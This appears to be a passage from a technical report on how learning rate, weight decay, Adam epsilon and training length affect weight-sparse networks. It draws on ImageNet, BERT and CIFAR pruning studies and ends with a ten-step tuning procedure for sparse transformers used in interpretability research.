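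In *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on ImageNet for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), keeping the other settings standard. They used AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse phases. The dense model reached its best accuracy after 88 epochs and then began to overfit. Models with 80% and 90% sparsity did best at 250 epochs. At 95% and 98% sparsity, accuracy was still rising at 500 epochs, the longest run.

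After about 100 epochs, the usual training length, a 95% sparse model had roughly the same training loss as a dense model after 24. Comparing the two at that length therefore compares a fully trained dense model with a sparse model that is only about a quarter trained.

Training length can also change how sparse methods rank. At 95% sparsity, RigL's published accuracy is 70.0% after standard training and 74.6% after training five times as long. AC/DC's is 73.1% after standard training, so RigL ranks below or above it depending on which RigL result a table uses. When Kuznedelev and colleagues trained both methods for equal lengths, AC/DC did better. At 99% sparsity, RigL improved from 61.9% at five times the standard length to 68.5% at 100 times, and its developers still had not found its maximum accuracy.

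The slow training may be a learning-rate problem. If a model's steps are four times too small, it needs roughly four times as many of them, which is about the delay in the 95% sparse model. Kuznedelev and colleagues also found that the loss curved less sharply in sparse models than in the dense one at the end of training, so a higher rate would probably have been stable. They didn't sweep the learning rate at a fixed training length, so we can't tell from their result whether the sparse models needed more training or larger steps.

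Their BERT experiments are closer to the transformers this report covers. They fine-tuned an already 90% sparse BERT-base model on eight language tasks, five of which are in the table. "Best length" is the best result from runs of one to seven epochs. The new recipe unfreezes the network one block at a time, with a small search over learning rate and dropout.

| Task | Dense model | Sparse, dense recipe | Sparse, best length | Sparse, new recipe |
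|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 66.1 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 51.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
| STS-B | 88.9 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.2 |

The new recipe closed more than half of the gap between the sparse model and the dense baseline on six of the eight tasks, but had almost no effect on STS-B. These fractions may overstate the sparse model's gains relative to the dense baseline, which was not trained with the new recipe and might also have improved. Longer training alone did not reliably help, because the best length ranged from two to seven epochs and the sparse models overfitted when trained past it.

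Some dense settings do carry over. In 100-epoch ImageNet runs at 95% sparsity, Kuznedelev and colleagues tried four values of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Accuracy | Weights still at zero in the last dense phases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 70.5% | About 10% |
| 0.00001 | 73.5% | About 10% |
| 0.0001 (standard) | 74.9% | About 24% |
| 0.001 | 68.6% | About 60% |

The standard weight decay was the best of the four values tested. The last column shows the problem with higher values. AC/DC removes the mask in its dense phases, so any weight can become nonzero again, but a channel whose weights are all zero receives no gradient and stays at zero. Strong decay leaves more channels stuck this way. Gao and colleagues guard against a similar problem by requiring each neuron to keep at least four nonzero values.

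### Does equal capacity make the comparison fair?

Another unfairness is that most studies compare a sparse network with a dense one that has many more weights. In *Keep the Gradients Flowing*, Tessera, Hooker and Rosman (2021) tried to remove it by giving both networks the same depth, the same number of nonzero weights in each layer and the same distribution of initial weights. The sparse network was always 3076 neurons wide, with a fixed random mask, and its dense partner was between 308 and 2768 neurons wide. They trained more than 10,000 of these networks on small color images, with several optimizers and two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.1.

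Each configuration was tested with 15 sparse-dense pairs to see whether the sparse networks were more accurate. In the table, a value near 0 is strong evidence that the sparse networks were more accurate, and a value near 1 means that they tended to be less accurate. BN is batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's signal. L2 is weight decay added to the gradient. All the networks have four hidden layers and classify CIFAR-100 images.

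| Optimizer | Neither, rate 0.001 | BN, rate 0.001 | BN and L2, rate 0.001 | BN and L2, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.488 |
| Adagrad | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.963 |
| RMSProp | 0.001 | 0.117 | 0.914 | 0.008 |
| Adam | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.043 |

Whether sparse networks perform better depends on the training settings. With Adagrad, batch normalization and L2 regularization, they clearly do better at a learning rate of 0.001 and tend to do worse at 0.1. With RMSProp, the reverse holds. Some of these reversals could be chance, since the study runs dozens of tests on 15 pairs each, but the pattern in the first two columns is hard to attribute to chance.

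The counting argument suggests why. When the dense network is 308 wide, each of its hidden neurons reads 308 inputs, while a neuron in the sparse partner reads about 31. Both get the same learning rate, although the 1/n rule would give the sparse network ten times as much. Both also draw their initial weights from the same distribution, so each sparse layer shrinks the signal by an extra factor of √10. Over four layers that makes about 100. SGD does nothing about the small gradients that result, and without BN the sparse networks lose. BN restores the signal, and they win. Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradients themselves, so they need BN less. (Adagrad also rescales gradients but sides with SGD, perhaps because its steps keep shrinking during training.)

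Without batch normalization, L2 regularization lowered the accuracy of highly sparse networks trained with Adam, while it helped their dense counterparts. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to large gradients, to which they think Adam is sensitive. AdamW's decoupled weight decay gave smaller gradients and better accuracy. They found the same problem with Adam and L2 in Wide ResNet, a larger image network, under both random masks and magnitude pruning.

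### What carries over from image models?

The slow fall in training loss probably carries over to language models, because it depends on optimization, not the kind of data. The best number of epochs does not carry over, because the dense model in these image experiments stops improving when it overfits. A language model in pre-training often sees each text only once or a few times, so a dense model would also keep improving with more tokens. A fair test for language models compares whole curves of loss against tokens.

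The results without batch normalization matter less for transformers, which already normalize the signal between blocks. The sensitivity to L2 regularization is a reason to check that a codebase uses AdamW, since some optimizers named Adam add weight decay to the gradient.

### Can optimizer settings change the size of circuits?

Gao and colleagues judge a model by its loss and the average number of edges in its circuits. They report a 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models with similar loss. Optimizer settings can change both measures. If poor tuning raises the sparse model's loss, it has to be compared with a weaker dense model, and nobody knows how much larger or smaller that model's circuits would be than a better model's.

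Evidence suggests that a lower loss doesn't always bring smaller circuits. When Gao and colleagues trained on more tokens, the loss fell but the pruned circuits generally grew. A better learning rate might act like extra tokens and enlarge the circuits, or it might let the model use each connection better and shrink them. No published experiment appears to measure how the learning rate, ε or λ affects circuit size. Gao and colleagues plot only the loss in their ablations of these settings.

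Measuring circuit size also needs its own tuning. To find a small circuit, the researchers prune the model by training a set of switches that turn parts of it on or off, and this training has its own learning rate, weight decay and β2. They retune these settings for each model and task in 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, which makes 5120 runs per model for 20 tasks. Results were generally poor in the first rounds and much better by the end, so a team that stopped early would report larger circuits for the same model.

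Even a thorough search can mislead if it chooses optimizer settings purely for small circuits, because it might select models that are easy to prune into circuits for rules they had no reason to learn. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, pruning found such a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible pronoun task needed about ten nodes.

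### Which settings did the replications use?

The available descriptions cover architecture and density much better than optimization. The table compares the replication and two public models with the typical original. The number of inputs per neuron is the width times the density.

| Model | Layers, width | Density | Inputs per neuron | Tokens | Departures from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
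| Gao and colleagues, sparsest | 8, 2048 | About 1/1000 | 2 | Not comparable (Python code) | None |
| *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* | 2, from 1024 to 4096 | 1/64, 1/200, 1/500 | 16, 15, 8 | 2 billion | Exponential annealing, sparse activations in the residual stream, bridges |
| Public model *no_topk* | 2, 3072 | 1/100 | 31 | 1 billion | No activation sparsity |
| Public model *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* | 2, 1024 | 1/64 | 16 | 3 billion | Bridges |

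The bridges are extra layers that translate between the sparse model's activations and those of a dense model. Gao and colleagues also use bridges, but in separate experiments. Bridges add terms to the loss, so they could change the best learning rate. The replication's author regrets including them, though he expects similar results without them.

Neither the replication's appendix nor the model cards for *no_topk* and *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* list a learning rate, warmup, ε or λ. The appendix describes only what differs from the original recipe, which implies that ε and λ are both still 0.1. The learning rate can't be inferred this way because the original recipe has no single value for it.

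The omission matters because the two scaling rules give very different learning rates here. The replication's dense model is 128 wide, so each of its neurons has 128 inputs, and the 1/n rule would give the sparse models 8 to 16 times the dense model's learning rate. The dense model has 1.4 million nonzero weights and the sparse ones have 0.5 to 1.3 million, so the 1/√L0 factor would raise the rate by only 4% to 67%. If all four models were trained at the same nominal rate, the sparse ones may have trained too slowly, and a better rate could change how their circuits compare with the dense model's.

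Tuning differences could also distort comparisons of individual weights in sparse and dense models. The workshop paper *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in sparse models have a short description that holds up on new text, against 5% to 9% in dense models. What appears to be a revised version, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), puts the sparse figure at 12% to 31%. Both versions compare two sparse models with two dense ones. With so few models, differences in width, training length or tuning could explain part of the gap, but probably not a threefold gap.

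### A tuning procedure

Each step below names its support. Where a step goes beyond what anyone has measured, it is marked as inference.

1. Choose the mask regime. A static random mask suits work on cheaper training, and annealed magnitude masking suits work on readable circuits. Don't carry a learning-rate rule from one to the other, since Dey and colleagues found that SμPar overcorrects when the mask changes.

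2. For a static random mask, tune a small dense model and apply SμPar's factors to the hidden layers. Sweeps support this down to 64 inputs per neuron, and untuned large runs down to 16. Below that, treat the predicted rate as the top of the range to search. (Inference: at about nine inputs, a single step becomes as large as a typical weight.)

3. For annealed magnitude masking, multiply an ordinary warmup-and-decay schedule by 1/√L0 and sweep the peak. Gao and colleagues found that annealing brought no benefit without this factor. The exponent of one half is untested, so try others if the budget allows.

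4. Sweep the learning rate again at each density, in factors of two, and widen the range whenever the best value lies at its edge. The drift that Dey and colleagues measured under standard parameterization supports this, as does Gao and colleagues' practice of sweeping for every experiment. Give the dense baseline as many runs as the sparse model. (Inference, from the BERT and equal-capacity results above.)

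5. Repeat the best two or three rates at full training length. Sparse models train more slowly, so a short sweep may favor rates that are too high for a long run. (Inference from Kuznedelev and colleagues, who didn't vary the rate.)

6. Test warmup. Start at 1% of training and try 2% and 5%, each with the best learning rate and the next one up, which a longer warmup may make usable. Gao and colleagues' ablations support using warmup and lengthening it slightly. That the best length might depend on density is inference.

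7. Test ε together with the learning rate. Log the root-mean-square gradient after clipping, since a value of ε means little without it. Then compare 0.1 with a conventional 1e-8 and give each its own learning-rate sweep. (Inference: the published ablation stops at 0.001.)

8. Test λ at three or more values. Include one that keeps ηλ at its dense value. The ImageNet results show that a tenfold error in weight decay can cost between one and six points of accuracy at 95% sparsity. Holding ηλ constant across densities is inference from Wang and Aitchison's work on dense models. Track the loss on rare tokens separately, as the results of Pinto and colleagues suggest.

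9. If ε or λ has changed, repeat a narrow learning-rate sweep. Both settings interact with the rate, so the earlier optimum may have moved. (Inference from the update rule.)

10. If the goal is interpretability, measure circuit size for several settings whose losses are nearly equal. Keep the number of training tokens the same, since extra tokens tend to enlarge the circuits, and retune the pruning for each model. Choosing optimizer settings by circuit size as well as loss is inference, and worth doing only with a check that the circuits reflect what the full model does.
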